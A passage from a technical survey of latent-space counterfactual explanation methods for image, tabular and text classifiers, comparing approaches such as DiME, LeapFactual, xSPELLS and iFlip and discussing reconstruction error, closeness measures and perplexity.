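One of the loan examples resembles the moving background. The classifier gave an applicant a 94.6% probability of default. Latent-CF lowered this to 48.5% by cutting the loan from $22,000 to $12,600 and raising the credit score from 589 to 656, among other changes. It also raised the interest rate from 9.2% to 11.3%. Gradient descent directly on the table features lowered the rate to 7.8%, which suggests that a lower rate reduces this classifier's predicted probability of default. If so, the higher rate in the counterfactual increased that probability, and the other changes had to offset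 the increase.

Gradient descent can also stall. In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that the gradient may nearly vanish as it passes through the classifier and generator, especially when there are many classes and the path to the wanted one is long. In their test on handwritten digits, the classifier labelled the results of a gradient-based latent search as the wanted digit 82.8% of the time, and many of the results did not look like typical examples of that digit. They attribute this mainly to vanishing gradients. A successful search usually stops just past the classifier's boundary, where an image labelled 6 may still lack the features of a real 6.

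### Sampling points at random

xSPELLS, which explains classifiers of short texts, uses no gradient. It encodes the text, generates random latent points, and keeps those closest to the text's own code. In the standard settings, it generates 600 points and keeps 200. It decodes each point into a sentence and records the classifier's label. In its simplest form, the search then looks for

$$\min_i \lVert z_i - z \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(D(z_i)) \neq f(x)$$

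The full xSPELLS method adds a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, and trains it to predict the labels from the latent vectors. The counterfactuals come from points that have a different label from the original and fall outside its branch of the tree. They can be the nearest such points or a more varied selection. xSPELLS uses the tree only to choose examples because its questions concern latent coordinates.

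xSPELLS needs only a model's labels, so it can explain models without usable gradients, such as random forests. But it needs an autoencoder that produces sensible sentences in the right style. Its 200 sampled points also cannot cover much of a latent space with 500 or 768 coordinates, the sizes used in its experiments. A sample may therefore include few sentences with another label, or none close to the original.

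If a classifier labels "the stupid brown fox" as hate speech, xSPELLS might return "lovely brown cat". The change from "stupid" to "lovely" seems relevant, but "fox" has also changed to "cat". Random noise moves every latent coordinate at once, so unrelated words may change even in a latent space without entanglement.

### Training a network to make the move

Searching again for every input takes time. CounterfactualGAN, which Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021), in *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals*, built for text, learns the move beforehand. After training, it needs one pass through three networks:

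$$x' = D\big(G(E(x), y')\big)$$

The network *G* takes the latent code and the desired output *y′* and returns a new code. For example, given "I loved how the police helped me solve my case", such a method should produce a sentence like "I hated how the police helped me solve my case".

In the first of two training phases, Robeer and colleagues adjust an encoder (the language model BERT) and a decoder together until the decoder can rebuild the texts in the dataset. They also train a discriminator with two outputs. One estimates whether a latent code comes from a real text, and the other approximates the classifier by predicting its label from the code. This approximation is needed because the classifier takes words as input, and gradients cannot pass back through a discrete choice of words.

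In the second phase, they freeze the encoder and decoder and train *G* to reduce three losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{tgt}\,\mathcal{L}_{tgt} + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

The adversarial loss is low when the discriminator classifies the new code as real. The target loss is low when the model imitating the classifier assigns the desired output to that code. To compute the reconstruction loss, *G* converts the new code back into one for the original output, and the loss measures how far the result is from the original, both as a code and as text. This discourages *G* from discarding parts of the sentence needed to recover the original.

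Robeer and colleagues need only the classifier's outputs, and the same design works for models that predict a number instead of a class, but they have to repeat the training for each new classifier. *G* also learns from the imitation, so wherever the imitation is wrong, *G* may learn changes that do not affect the real classifier's output. To reduce this risk, the method produces several candidates and returns the one whose classification by the real classifier is closest to the target, which helps if at least one candidate works.

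### Guiding a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, let the classifier steer a diffusion model while it removes noise. Their method, DiME, does not begin with pure noise. It adds a moderate amount to the original image:

$$z_\tau = \sqrt{a_\tau}\,x + \sqrt{1 - a_\tau}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is random noise and *a*<sub>τ</sub> is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise level τ rises. The latent vector is thus a noisy image the same size as the input. Jeanneret and colleagues use 60 of the model's 200 noise levels, which blurs the details but keeps the overall picture.

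At each noise level *t*, the model would normally draw the next, slightly cleaner picture from a bell curve with mean μ and spread Σ. DiME shifts the mean:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,g_t,\ \Sigma(z_t)\big), \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t}\big[\lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{class} + \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_{perc}\big]$$

The classification loss pulls the picture towards the target class, and the perceptual loss keeps it similar to the original. The classifier was not trained on noisy pictures, so its output for *z*<sub>t</sub> would be unreliable. DiME therefore uses the diffusion model to fully denoise the picture from each noise level and computes the gradient on this clean version, *x*<sub>t</sub>. Backpropagating through all the denoising steps would take too much memory, so Jeanneret and colleagues treat *z*<sub>t</sub> as if it were *x*<sub>t</sub>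 with noise added in a single step. This approximation produces the factor 1/√*a*<sub>t</sub>.

If the finished image does not change the decision, DiME starts over with a larger weight λ<sub>c</sub> on the classification loss. It tries the values 8, 10 and 15, and if none works, the attempt counts as a failure. The method needs the classifier's gradients and one diffusion model, which requires no class labels and does not depend on the classifier.

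DiME is slow because it generates a clean image at every noise level. It also seems to work best for small changes. In tests reported in *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded on 97% of faces when adding or removing a smile, but it changed none of the decisions when the task was to turn horses into zebras or one kind of cat into another. Because the added noise is random, two runs on the same photograph may return different explanations. Jeanneret and colleagues welcome this variety, because a decision can have several explanations.

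### Moving along a learned flow

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 use flow matching, a way of training a network to carry points from one distribution to another. The network *v* gives a velocity for every position *z* and time *t*, and the point moves according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = v(z, t)$$

The network is trained to output the velocity *z*₁ − *z*₀ at a random point on the straight line between a starting point *z*₀ and an end point *z*₁. After training, a point is moved in small steps along the velocity the network outputs. Unlike the denoising in DiME, these steps add no randomness.

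**LeapFactual** uses a flow between random noise at time 0 and the latent codes of real images at time 1. The network also receives the label that the classifier gives the image. For a counterfactual, Cao and colleagues run the flow backwards with the current label *y*, then forwards with the wanted label *y′*:

$$z_{lift} = z + \gamma \int_1^0 v(z_t, t, y)\,dt, \qquad z' = z_{lift} + \gamma \int_0^1 v(z_t, t, y')\,dt$$

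Cao and colleagues call these two moves lifting and landing. The network receives the label separately, so the noise does not have to store it. Ideally, lifting a handwritten 9 removes whatever makes it a 9 but keeps the slant and thickness of the strokes, and landing adds the features of a 7. A full step (γ = 1) replaces the class completely. They usually take many smaller steps, decoding and checking the classifier's label after each one. On the handwritten digits, the classifier gave 98.7% of the results the intended label.

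LeapFactual needs only labels, so a person could replace the classifier. Cao and colleagues simulated this by using CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, to label faces as smiling or not. The share of faces with the wanted label rose from 71% after five rounds of lifting and landing to 99% after twenty.

The flow learns from the classifier's labels, so each classifier needs its own flow, even if the image generator stays the same. Training takes a lot of computation when the latent space has many dimensions. A more basic problem is that the flow learns every difference between images with one label and images with another. If the animals in the worked example usually had different backgrounds, the flow would change the background along with the legs, whether or not the background affected the classifier's output.

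Cao and colleagues also offer a version that continues past the classifier's boundary by taking slightly larger steps when landing than when lifting. They tested both versions on a galaxy classifier trained with only a fifth of the available data. Adding the ordinary counterfactuals to the training set lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding the extended ones instead raised it to 82.4%. The extended counterfactuals evidently contained information about galaxies that the classifier had not yet learned. This makes them good training data, but it can be a drawback in an explanation, which is supposed to show what the classifier has learned.

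**CLEAR** needs no training of its own, because Zeng and colleagues combine an existing autoencoder with an existing flow. They mix the image's latent code with noise, in a ratio of 60 to 40, and let the flow clean it up in 20 steps. At each step they decode an estimate of the finished image and compute the direction *u* in which the latent code would have to move to please the classifier. This direction may partly oppose the flow's own velocity *v*. If it does, they split *u* into a part parallel to *v* and a part at right angles to it, and weaken only the parallel part:

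$$\hat{u} = u_{\perp} + (1 - \beta)\,u_{\parallel}, \qquad \beta = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{-\cos(u, v)}{0.5},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The clip function keeps β between 0 and 1. If the cosine of the angle between *u* and *v* is −0.25, β is 0.5 and half of the opposing part remains. If the cosine is −0.5 or lower, none of it remains. The method then limits the size of the adjusted direction, so that the classifier cannot overpower the flow, and adds it to the flow's velocity.

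Zeng and colleagues tested the two simpler choices on smiles. Always removing the opposing part lowered the success rate from 99.6% to 95.6%. Never removing it kept the success rate but changed an average of 2.2 facial attributes besides the smile, instead of 1.3. The compromise makes sense if the aim is a natural picture, but it means the generator can override the classifier, and the flow might resist the kind of strange feature to which the classifier responds strongly.

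**CounterFlow** turns the original image directly into the counterfactual, without passing through noise. The network of Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, receives both the current class *y*₀ and the wanted class *y*₁, and works on pixels:

$$x' = x + \int_0^1 v(x_t, t, y_0, y_1)\,dt$$

CounterFlow uses a latent space only in training, to decide which images to pair, so it does not produce latent-space counterfactuals in the strict sense. For each image of one class, Sevellec and colleagues search a batch of images from the other class for the one with the most similar latent code, then train the flow to transform the first into the second. Another loss, weighted more heavily towards the end of the path between them, rewards steps that the classifier assigns to the target class. Training therefore requires the classifier's gradients, but afterwards the only classifier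 output needed is the label for the original image.

The classifier assigned the target class to 99.6% of CounterFlow's handwritten digits and to all of its small colour photographs. These images measured at most 32 by 32 pixels, and how well the method works on more detailed ones is still unknown. CounterFlow also has no stopping rule. In most of the paths that Sevellec and colleagues show, the decision flips early, and the rest of the path makes the image more typical of its new class. The finished counterfactual may therefore contain many changes made after the flip.

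The methods make quite different demands on someone who wants to explain a particular model:

| Method | Access to the classifier | What must exist first | Work for a new classifier of the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-CF | Gradients | An autoencoder | None |
| xSPELLS | Labels | A text autoencoder | None |
| CounterfactualGAN | Outputs | Encoder, decoder, discriminator and *G* | Train again |
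| Step along *w* | Full access | A classifier built as an invertible network | Build it the same way |
| DiME | Gradients | A diffusion model | None |
| LeapFactual | Labels | An image generator and a flow | Train a new flow |
| CLEAR | Gradients and internal activations | An autoencoder and a flow | None |
| CounterFlow | Gradients in training, then labels | A flow, and an autoencoder for pairing | Train a new flow |

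An outside auditor who sees only a classifier's decisions can use xSPELLS, CounterfactualGAN or LeapFactual. The last two also require collecting the classifier's decisions on a whole training set.

### When the decoded original already differs from the input

Reconstruction error is the difference between an input and what the decoder returns for its unchanged latent code. Alipour and colleagues note that autoencoders tend to lose detail in complex images. Text autoencoders may keep the meaning of a sentence but change its words.

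Suppose the real image in the worked example has leg position 1, colour 1 and background 0.5. The encoder stores the legs and the colour, so *z* is (1, 1) as before, but the decoder then sets the background to 0.8. The counterfactual has a background of 0. A comparison with the input shows a fall of 0.5, although the search lowered the background by 0.8 and the reconstruction had raised it by 0.3. The total change always splits up in this way:

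$$x' - x = \underbrace{\big(x' - D(E(x))\big)}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{\big(D(E(x)) - x\big)}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

Encoding and decoding can alter an input even without a search, so one should compare the counterfactual with the decoded original as well as with the input. The comparison with the decoded original isolates the effect of the search, while the comparison with the input shows everything that differs from the case the person asked about. A refused applicant, for example, knows only her own application, not its decoded version. One should also run the classifier on the decoded original, because if the decision has already changed, the reconstruction caused the change and the search does not explain it.

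Cao and colleagues take their starting label from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original input, and on the handwritten digits they also measure similarity against that reconstruction. This is a fair way to compare search methods that share an autoencoder, but it leaves out the reconstruction error. That error can be large enough to dominate the results, which is partly why Sevellec and colleagues did not run LeapFactual on their colour photographs.

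Zeng and colleagues instead put the original pixels back wherever no change should occur:

$$x' = M \odot D(z_1) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

The mask *M* is 1 inside an editable region and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and *z*₁ is the latent code at the end of the flow. The region comes from Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most support a given class. The top 5% of pixels for smiles and the top 30% for animals are kept, reduced to one connected patch, and widened slightly. Without the restored pixels, the decisions flipped just as often, but the results lay further from real images.

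Restoring the original pixels outside the region removes the reconstruction error there, but the error inside the region remains. As Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, having no error outside the region does not show that the region is the right one. If the classifier relies on something outside it, the finished counterfactual cannot show that reliance.

Alipour and colleagues avoid reconstruction error by explaining decisions about faces that their GAN generated. Each face has an exact latent code, but none is a photograph that someone submitted. Invertible networks can decode a real input exactly, and CounterFlow never has to decode one. With either approach, changing a feature such as the legs can still change the background.

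In one loan application from the published Latent-CF results, the interest rate rises from 9.2% in the original to 11.3% in the counterfactual. The search may have raised the rate because the latent space ties it to other features, or the autoencoder may have raised it before the search began. Comparing the original with its decoded version would help separate these explanations, but the published results don't include the decoded version.

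## Checking whether the generated example still resembles the original

A decoded sentence can change the classifier's decision and still explain very little if almost every word has changed. Delaunay and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how often this happens, by running six methods on the same texts. Their results support their doubts about latent-space methods on closeness to the original, but less clearly on their other measures.

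### Six methods on the same short texts

Delaunay and colleagues chose three tasks: telling fake news headlines from real ones, finding spam among text messages, and deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. For each task they trained three kinds of classifier: a random forest of 500 decision trees, a neural network that works on word counts, and DistilBERT, a compact language model. The classifiers labeled every text message correctly, but only 67 to 82% of the film reviews. The researchers then used each method to explain the decisions on 100 texts per task and classifier.

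SEDC, Growing Net and Growing Language edit words directly, Polyjuice rewrites the sentence with a language model, and xSPELLS and CounterfactualGAN change a latent vector and decode it. The paper prints sample outputs for all six:

| Method | Film review | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Original | This is one of Polanski's best films | Obama To Apply For Political Asylum In Moneygall |
| SEDC | This is one of (three words masked) | (three words masked) For Political Asylum In Moneygall |
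| Growing Net | This is one of Polanski's ill films | Obama To hold For Political Asylum In Moneygall |
| Growing Language | This is one of Polanski's worst films | Obama To Apply For Hilarious Asylum In Moneygall |
| Polyjuice | This is one of Polanski's worst movies | Obama is expected To apply for political asylum in Guantanamo Bay |
| xSPELLS | No output | why most states are struggling to |
| CounterfactualGAN | this is one of shot kingdom intelligence's all | No output |

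When "worst" replaces "best", the reader can see at once which word mattered. CounterfactualGAN's sentence keeps the original opening but then becomes incoherent, and the xSPELLS headline has almost nothing in common with the headline it is supposed to explain. "Hilarious Asylum" is absurd but still informative, because only one word differs and that word changed the decision.

Direct edits can also badly distort the original text. In a spam message that mentions a quiz and offers a DVD player as a prize, Growing Net turned the player into a "videodisc musician", presumably because WordNet also lists the musical sense of "player". It also changed several other words. xSPELLS replaced the same message with a string of mostly common words that mentions neither the quiz nor the prize.

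### Measuring closeness, success and speed

Delaunay and colleagues measured closeness in two ways. The first, Levenshtein edit distance, is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "best" to "worst" takes three single-letter edits: replacing *b* with *w*, replacing *e* with *o*, and inserting an *r*.

For the second, they gave both texts to Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, and compared the two vectors. This can detect a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. However, it measures closeness in another latent space, so a person can't easily check why two sentences received their score.

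Growing Net did well on both measures, and xSPELLS changed the texts most. Polyjuice's outputs ranged from close to the original to far from it. SEDC had to mask more of the text as the classifiers became more complex.

The label flip rate is the share of texts for which a method finds an example that the classifier decides differently. In the table, each range covers the three classifiers, and the last column gives the average time per explanation across all tasks:

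| Method | Headlines | Spam | Film reviews | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 82–100% | 42–56% | 92–98% | 12–31 |
| Growing Net | 80–90% | 29–84% | 90–98% | 1–11 |
| Growing Language | 77–84% | 17–61% | 92% | 34–88 |
| Polyjuice | 21–26% | 14–17% | 29–33% | 29–82 |
| xSPELLS | 68–78% | 91–98% | 76–91% | 16–219 |
| CounterfactualGAN | 9–18% | 3–14% | 48–50% | about 1 |

CounterfactualGAN failed on at least half of the texts in every test, but xSPELLS beat every direct-edit method on spam for every classifier. Averaged over all nine combinations of task and classifier, xSPELLS had the highest flip rate of the six methods, at 85%, against 78% for both SEDC and Growing Net.

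A latent-space method found more counterfactuals here, but probably by staying less close to the original texts. A method that may return an unrelated text has many more ways to change a decision than one that must keep most of the words. Delaunay and colleagues note that their two methods could also find more counterfactuals with a wider search, though this would take longer.

The runtimes are also mixed. CounterfactualGAN took about a second per text, but only after 72 to 113 minutes of training for each dataset. With DistilBERT, Growing Net took 7 seconds for a headline and 11 for a text message, so CounterfactualGAN would take less time overall only after roughly 700 texts. With the two simpler classifiers, Growing Net took only one or two seconds, so CounterfactualGAN would save almost no time per text.

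xSPELLS took 84 to 219 seconds with the simpler classifiers but only 16 to 24 with DistilBERT. That is faster than Growing Language on the same model and about as fast as SEDC. Delaunay and colleagues say that direct-edit methods are fast enough to explain decisions in real time, but among their three this is true only of Growing Net.

### Why a small latent step can rewrite a whole sentence

Both fully opaque methods are designed to stay near the original's latent code, yet the sentences they generate are often far from the original, partly because text consists of separate words. Suppose a decoder has produced "This is a" and gives "good" a probability of 0.51 and "poor" 0.49. A tiny step in the latent space can make "poor" more likely, so the decoder produces that word instead. A similarly small step in an image model might only make some pixels slightly darker. Many text decoders also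 base each word on the ones before it, so one early change can alter everything that follows.

Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, analysed decoders whose probabilities change smoothly. For any sentence *x* and any two latent vectors, they assume that

$$|\log p(x \mid z_1) - \log p(x \mid z_2)| \le L\,\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert$$

where *L* is a constant. A step of length δ can therefore raise or lower the log probability of any sentence by at most *L*δ. If the most probable sentence leads the next one by more than 2*L*δ, it stays in front. If the lead is smaller, the other sentence may take over, and nothing in the formula requires the two to be similar.

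One of their examples shows such a jump. They computed a "sentiment vector" by subtracting the average code of 100 negative sentences from that of 100 positive ones, then added it to the code of "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy". With an ordinary adversarial autoencoder, adding the vector once or one and a half times left the sentence unchanged, and adding it twice produced "the food is entirely and beef".

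The second reason is that training may never have placed similar sentences close together. An adversarial autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its inputs and to make its latent codes, taken together, look like draws from a fixed distribution, usually a bell curve. Shen and colleagues proved that if the encoder can produce any mapping, every way of assigning the training sentences to latent points allows equally good reconstruction. The training objective therefore doesn't favor an arrangement that groups similar sentences over a random one.

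One test used 500 artificial sequences of zeros and ones, which formed five clearly separate groups. The autoencoder reconstructed every sequence perfectly but mixed the groups together in its latent space. On restaurant reviews, a complaint about a bland crab sandwich was among the five nearest neighbours of a sentence praising a waitress called Katie.

Their remedy is to delete random words from each sentence and train the network to restore the original. Sentences that share many words can then turn into the same damaged sentence, so the network does better if it gives them similar codes. With this change, 1.5 to 2 times as many of a sentence's closest neighbours in wording were also neighbours in the latent space.

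Even so, changing the sentiment removed much of the original text. When Shen and colleagues added one and a half times the sentiment vector, 73.6% of the sentences switched sentiment, according to a classifier. Their overlap with the original wording was 18.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding twice the vector raised the success rate to 91.8% but reduced the overlap to 7.3. The tasteless, slimy food became "sensational and fresh" with the smaller step and "gigantic" with the larger one.

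The theorem doesn't apply directly to xSPELLS, which uses a variational autoencoder, a type of model that can have the opposite problem. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the standard version ignored the latent code entirely and could hardly reconstruct anything. A decoder that ignores the code may write a good sentence that has nothing to do with the input.

The comparison by Delaunay and colleagues also doesn't show how much of the damage came from the search. They measured the distance from the original text to the finished counterfactual, but not to the text the decoder returned for the unchanged code. With CounterfactualGAN, "Polanski" may already have been missing from that text.

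Poor reconstruction is much less of a problem for newer text autoencoders. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) uses the first layers of a small language model as the encoder and the later layers as the decoder. The best version reproduced 97.4% of news texts of up to 1,024 tokens (about 760 words) without error. An earlier autoencoder with 15 times as many parameters did so for 13.4%.

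Noise in the latent code also harms reconstruction less than it used to. In *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), reconstruction accuracy stays around 0.92 under moderate noise and declines gradually as the noise increases.

Neither paper tests counterfactuals, and tolerance to noise doesn't establish whether a counterfactual would resemble the original. If small steps decode to the same sentence, a search has to take larger ones, and the first different sentence it finds may be a close variant or something unrelated. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge a tension between faithful reconstruction, short codes and a smooth latent space. They prioritized reconstruction, so a search with their autoencoder would at least start from the right sentence.

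### What perplexity can and cannot detect

To estimate how natural the counterfactuals sounded, Delaunay and colleagues used perplexity in place of the user studies that are more common for this purpose. For a text of *n* tokens, the usual formula, as given by Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

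where *p* is the probability a language model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. If every token gets a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Delaunay and colleagues describe a different calculation, in which they divided the mean squared error of a GPT model's next-word predictions by the highest value among all the counterfactuals. This is an unusual way to score word predictions, so their results aren't comparable with ordinary perplexities from other studies.

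By this score, CounterfactualGAN produced the most plausible texts of the six methods, SEDC and Polyjuice produced the least plausible, and the other three were in between. In the French version of the paper, Delaunay and colleagues also ran significance tests and found clear differences between all pairs of methods except those among the middle three, so CounterfactualGAN's first place is unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper prints only two of CounterfactualGAN's outputs, the Polanski sentence and an equally garbled text message, and neither reads as plausible.

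The two samples may be unusually bad. The methods may also have been scored on different texts. A method is scored only on the counterfactuals it produces, and CounterfactualGAN produced few, so its average may come mainly from the easiest cases. SEDC's low rank is partly an artefact, because the language model processes its masks as if they were words. Polyjuice's rank is harder to explain, since its printed outputs for the review and the headline read better than most of the others.

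A more basic limitation is that the perplexity formula doesn't include the original text, so a common sentence about something else can score very well. Shen and colleagues point out that perplexity cannot detect a model that keeps producing the same few common sentences. Leaving the text unchanged also helps keep perplexity low. With the smallest sentiment step, their ordinary autoencoder had a low perplexity of 33.7 but changed the sentiment of only 7.2% of the sentences.

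Perplexity does detect some kinds of damage. In the same test, it rose to 139.8 with the largest step, when sentences like the one about beef appeared. But average perplexity over a method's successes is weak evidence that its texts are plausible. A fairer evaluation would compare each counterfactual with its own original, use only texts for which every method succeeded, and print a random sample of the outputs.

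### How far the comparison reaches

The comparison had no human participants, so it can't show whether readers would learn more from "ill films" than from three masked words. Each task had only two classes, and all the texts were in English. The three generators date from 2021 and 2022. Polyjuice was not designed to explain a particular classifier, which probably caused many of its failures.

The texts averaged 12 to 21 words, which Delaunay and colleagues argue made counterfactuals harder to find because there were fewer words to change. But short texts may have helped the latent-space methods stay close to the original. A decoder has to reproduce the whole text, including the hundreds of words that a direct edit can leave untouched in a long document.

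Delaunay and colleagues also designed two of the three direct-edit methods, and they ran the three generators with default settings. This matters more for closeness than for the flip rates, because Growing Net, one of their own methods, is their main example of a method that does better on closeness than the opaque ones. On flip rates, SEDC, which they did not design, did about as well as Growing Net.

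Two methods are a small sample of those that use latent spaces. One changed 68 to 98% of the decisions and the other 3 to 50%, so the label "opaque", which applies to both, is a poor guide to how often a method succeeds. The outputs of both tend to drift away from the original, and the work on autoencoders gives independent reasons to expect this from generators of that period.

### Edits written by prompted language models

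Many recent methods for text ask a large language model to write the counterfactual. An early example, *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023), prompted a model to change one concept in a text, such as the ambiance in a restaurant review, and keep related concepts fixed. The difference between the classifier's outputs for the two texts estimates the concept's effect, even if the decision stays the same. Because generating text was slow and expensive, Gat and colleagues also developed a method that looks for a similar existing text instead, which was up to 1,000 times faster.

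A single prompt often fails to change the classifier's decision, so Wang and colleagues built iFlip, which prompts a language model repeatedly. The language model writes a counterfactual and the classifier checks it. If the decision is not the intended one, the language model tries again using feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of words that influenced its decision, or the language model's own written advice. The loop stops at the first success, which proved important because further rounds often undid a change that had already worked.

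The iFlip experiments used three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to explain a BERT classifier. On film reviews, iFlip changed 96 to 100% of the classifier's decisions. On news articles, which the classifier sorts into four topics, it changed 73 to 98%, while a method that sends a single plain request changed 16 to 42%.

The hardest task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. iFlip succeeded in 44 to 66% of these cases when it edited the first sentence, and in 54 to 83% when it edited the second. On average across all tests, its success rate was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of three other methods based on language models, but its edited texts were about 5% less similar to the originals.

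The average loss is small, but it varies widely between tasks. The similarity score compares sentence vectors and has a maximum of 1. iFlip's film reviews scored 0.80 to 0.90 even with their sentiment reversed, while its news articles scored only 0.46 to 0.54. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because moving an article from business to sport almost always requires changing its subject. Similarity scores are therefore not comparable across tasks.

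Some of iFlip's edits also change much more than the task seems to require. One article reported that the mining company Gold Fields had won an appeal in its fight against a hostile takeover. iFlip's second attempt moved the article from "business" to "world", but it removed the takeover and made the text about a global debate on mining and international stability. Wang and colleagues present this as an improvement in completeness and realism. The new text is more readable than "shot kingdom intelligence's all", but it does little to show which part of the original article made it a business story.

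Their small user study may even have favoured such rewriting. Three people rated ten counterfactuals from each of three methods and gave iFlip an average of 5.13 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, against 2.93 and 2.67 for the other two. The instructions gave the example of a company reporting "lower profits this sports quarter", which the classifier assigns to sport, and advised participants to give it only one or two points for completeness because the text is still about business. Yet a reader could learn a great deal about the classifier from this edit, since one misplaced word was enough to change its decision.

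*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten open models from two families explain their own decisions about film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classified the edited text.

Model size made the biggest difference to how often the edits changed the model's own decision. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, succeeded on 3 to 6% of the film reviews, depending on the prompt. The two largest, with 70 and 72 billion, succeeded in 82 to 96% of cases across both tasks. On average, each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Most of the edits stayed fairly close to the original.

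Kalyvas and colleagues also checked whether the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. Even for the two largest models, only 44 to 61% of the edits did. When the models were prompted to first name the words behind their decision and then change only those, the edits usually became smaller and matched the human markings better, but they did not consistently change more decisions. Kalyvas and colleagues suspect that such edits reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's reasons. They consider such counterfactuals useful evidence about a model's behaviour, but warn against treating them as direct access to its reasoning.

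With prompting, the request and the result are both readable, but the language model that connects them is again a black box. iFlip would probably sit next to Polyjuice on the scale used by Delaunay and colleagues, with its prompt serving as the control code. One of iFlip's own tests shows that the prompt may reveal little about the edit. When the smallest language model edited the first sentence of a pair, it changed 51% of the classifier's decisions without feedback. It changed 56 to 62% with a list of words that had influenced the classifier, depending on how Wang and colleagues chose the words, and 67% with a list of random words.

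Wang and colleagues observe that the language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of keeping to the listed words. In one run, the model had to change a sentence about a man making designs in the dirt outside so that it contradicted the sentence it was paired with. The model could have tried replacing "outside" with "indoors", but it wrote that a man was carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors, though nothing in the prompt explains why it introduced a carpet.

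## Checking whether the changes come from the classifier or the generator

The carpet in iFlip's edit could be there for three reasons. The classifier may treat clean carpets as evidence, the language model may tend to put carpets in indoor scenes, or this run may have produced the word by chance. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for images, where it is hard to tell whether a counterfactual reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about how images look, or an artefact of the search.

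A realistic image that flips the classifier's decision doesn't show whether the changes came from the classifier or the generator, because images made without the classifier can flip it too. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) made counterfactual brain scans this way. They trained their networks on scans with and without tumours, and split each latent code into a part that both groups share and a part specific to tumours. They then added the tumour part to healthy scans or removed it from scans with tumours, and tested the results on a separately trained classifier. Adding a tumour flipped the classifier's decision in 95.3% of cases, and removing one did so in 91.4%. With DiME, which follows the classifier's gradient, the rates were 94.7% for adding a tumour and 74.1% for removing one.

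He and Gori consider this independence an advantage, because the classifier's flaws cannot distort the pictures. That makes sense for showing how two groups of scans differ, but the method would return the same picture for every classifier. Suppose a second classifier for the artificial animals in the worked example uses only colour. A search guided by that classifier would change only the colour, whereas a generator that swaps everything distinguishing the two kinds of animal would also move the legs.

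### Undoing one change at a time

A direct way to find out which changes a classifier responds to is to undo them separately and run it again. In the worked example, the classifier computes 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.2 from the legs and the colour:

| Version | Legs | Colour | Background | Score | Flipped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded original | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 | Yes |
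| Background restored | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 | Yes |
| Colour restored | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | Yes |
| Legs restored | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 | No |

Restoring the background has no effect, so that change came from the generator. Restoring the colour moves the score by 0.5 but leaves the decision flipped, so the classifier uses colour, although this flip didn't need it. Only the leg change was necessary. The labels alone would not distinguish the colour change from the background change, so it is worth recording the scores too.

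Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* that needless details lead observers to believe the classifier relies on them. A changing background did mislead participants in the study by Sixt and colleagues.

The test works neatly here because the classifier adds up separate contributions. Suppose the score instead depends on whichever of the two features is smaller:

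$$f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2) - 0.6$$

The original now scores 0.4 and the counterfactual −0.6. Restoring the legs raises the counterfactual's score to −0.1, and restoring the colour leaves it at −0.6. The classifier uses both features, and either change alone would have flipped the decision. But the decision stays flipped after each restoration, so neither change looks necessary, and the colour looks as irrelevant as the background.

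Applying each change alone to the original reveals this. The leg change gives a score of −0.6 and the colour change −0.1, while the background change leaves it at 0.4. But if the score depends on the larger of the two features instead, neither change has any effect alone, because the other feature is still at 1. Undoing either change in the counterfactual then restores the original decision, so it is safer to run the test both ways. When three or more features interact, even that can miss something, and one has to try combinations of changes.

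Restoring original values is harder in a photograph than in a table, because someone has to decide which pixels belong to the background. Pasting those pixels around the changed part may also leave a visible seam. The image would then be unlike any in the classifier's training data, and the seam itself may affect the classifier's output.

### Leaving the generator out

Kelly and colleagues avoid confusing the classifier's effects with the generator's by not using a generator. Their method searches for a small change to a medical image that would switch its classification from healthy to diseased.

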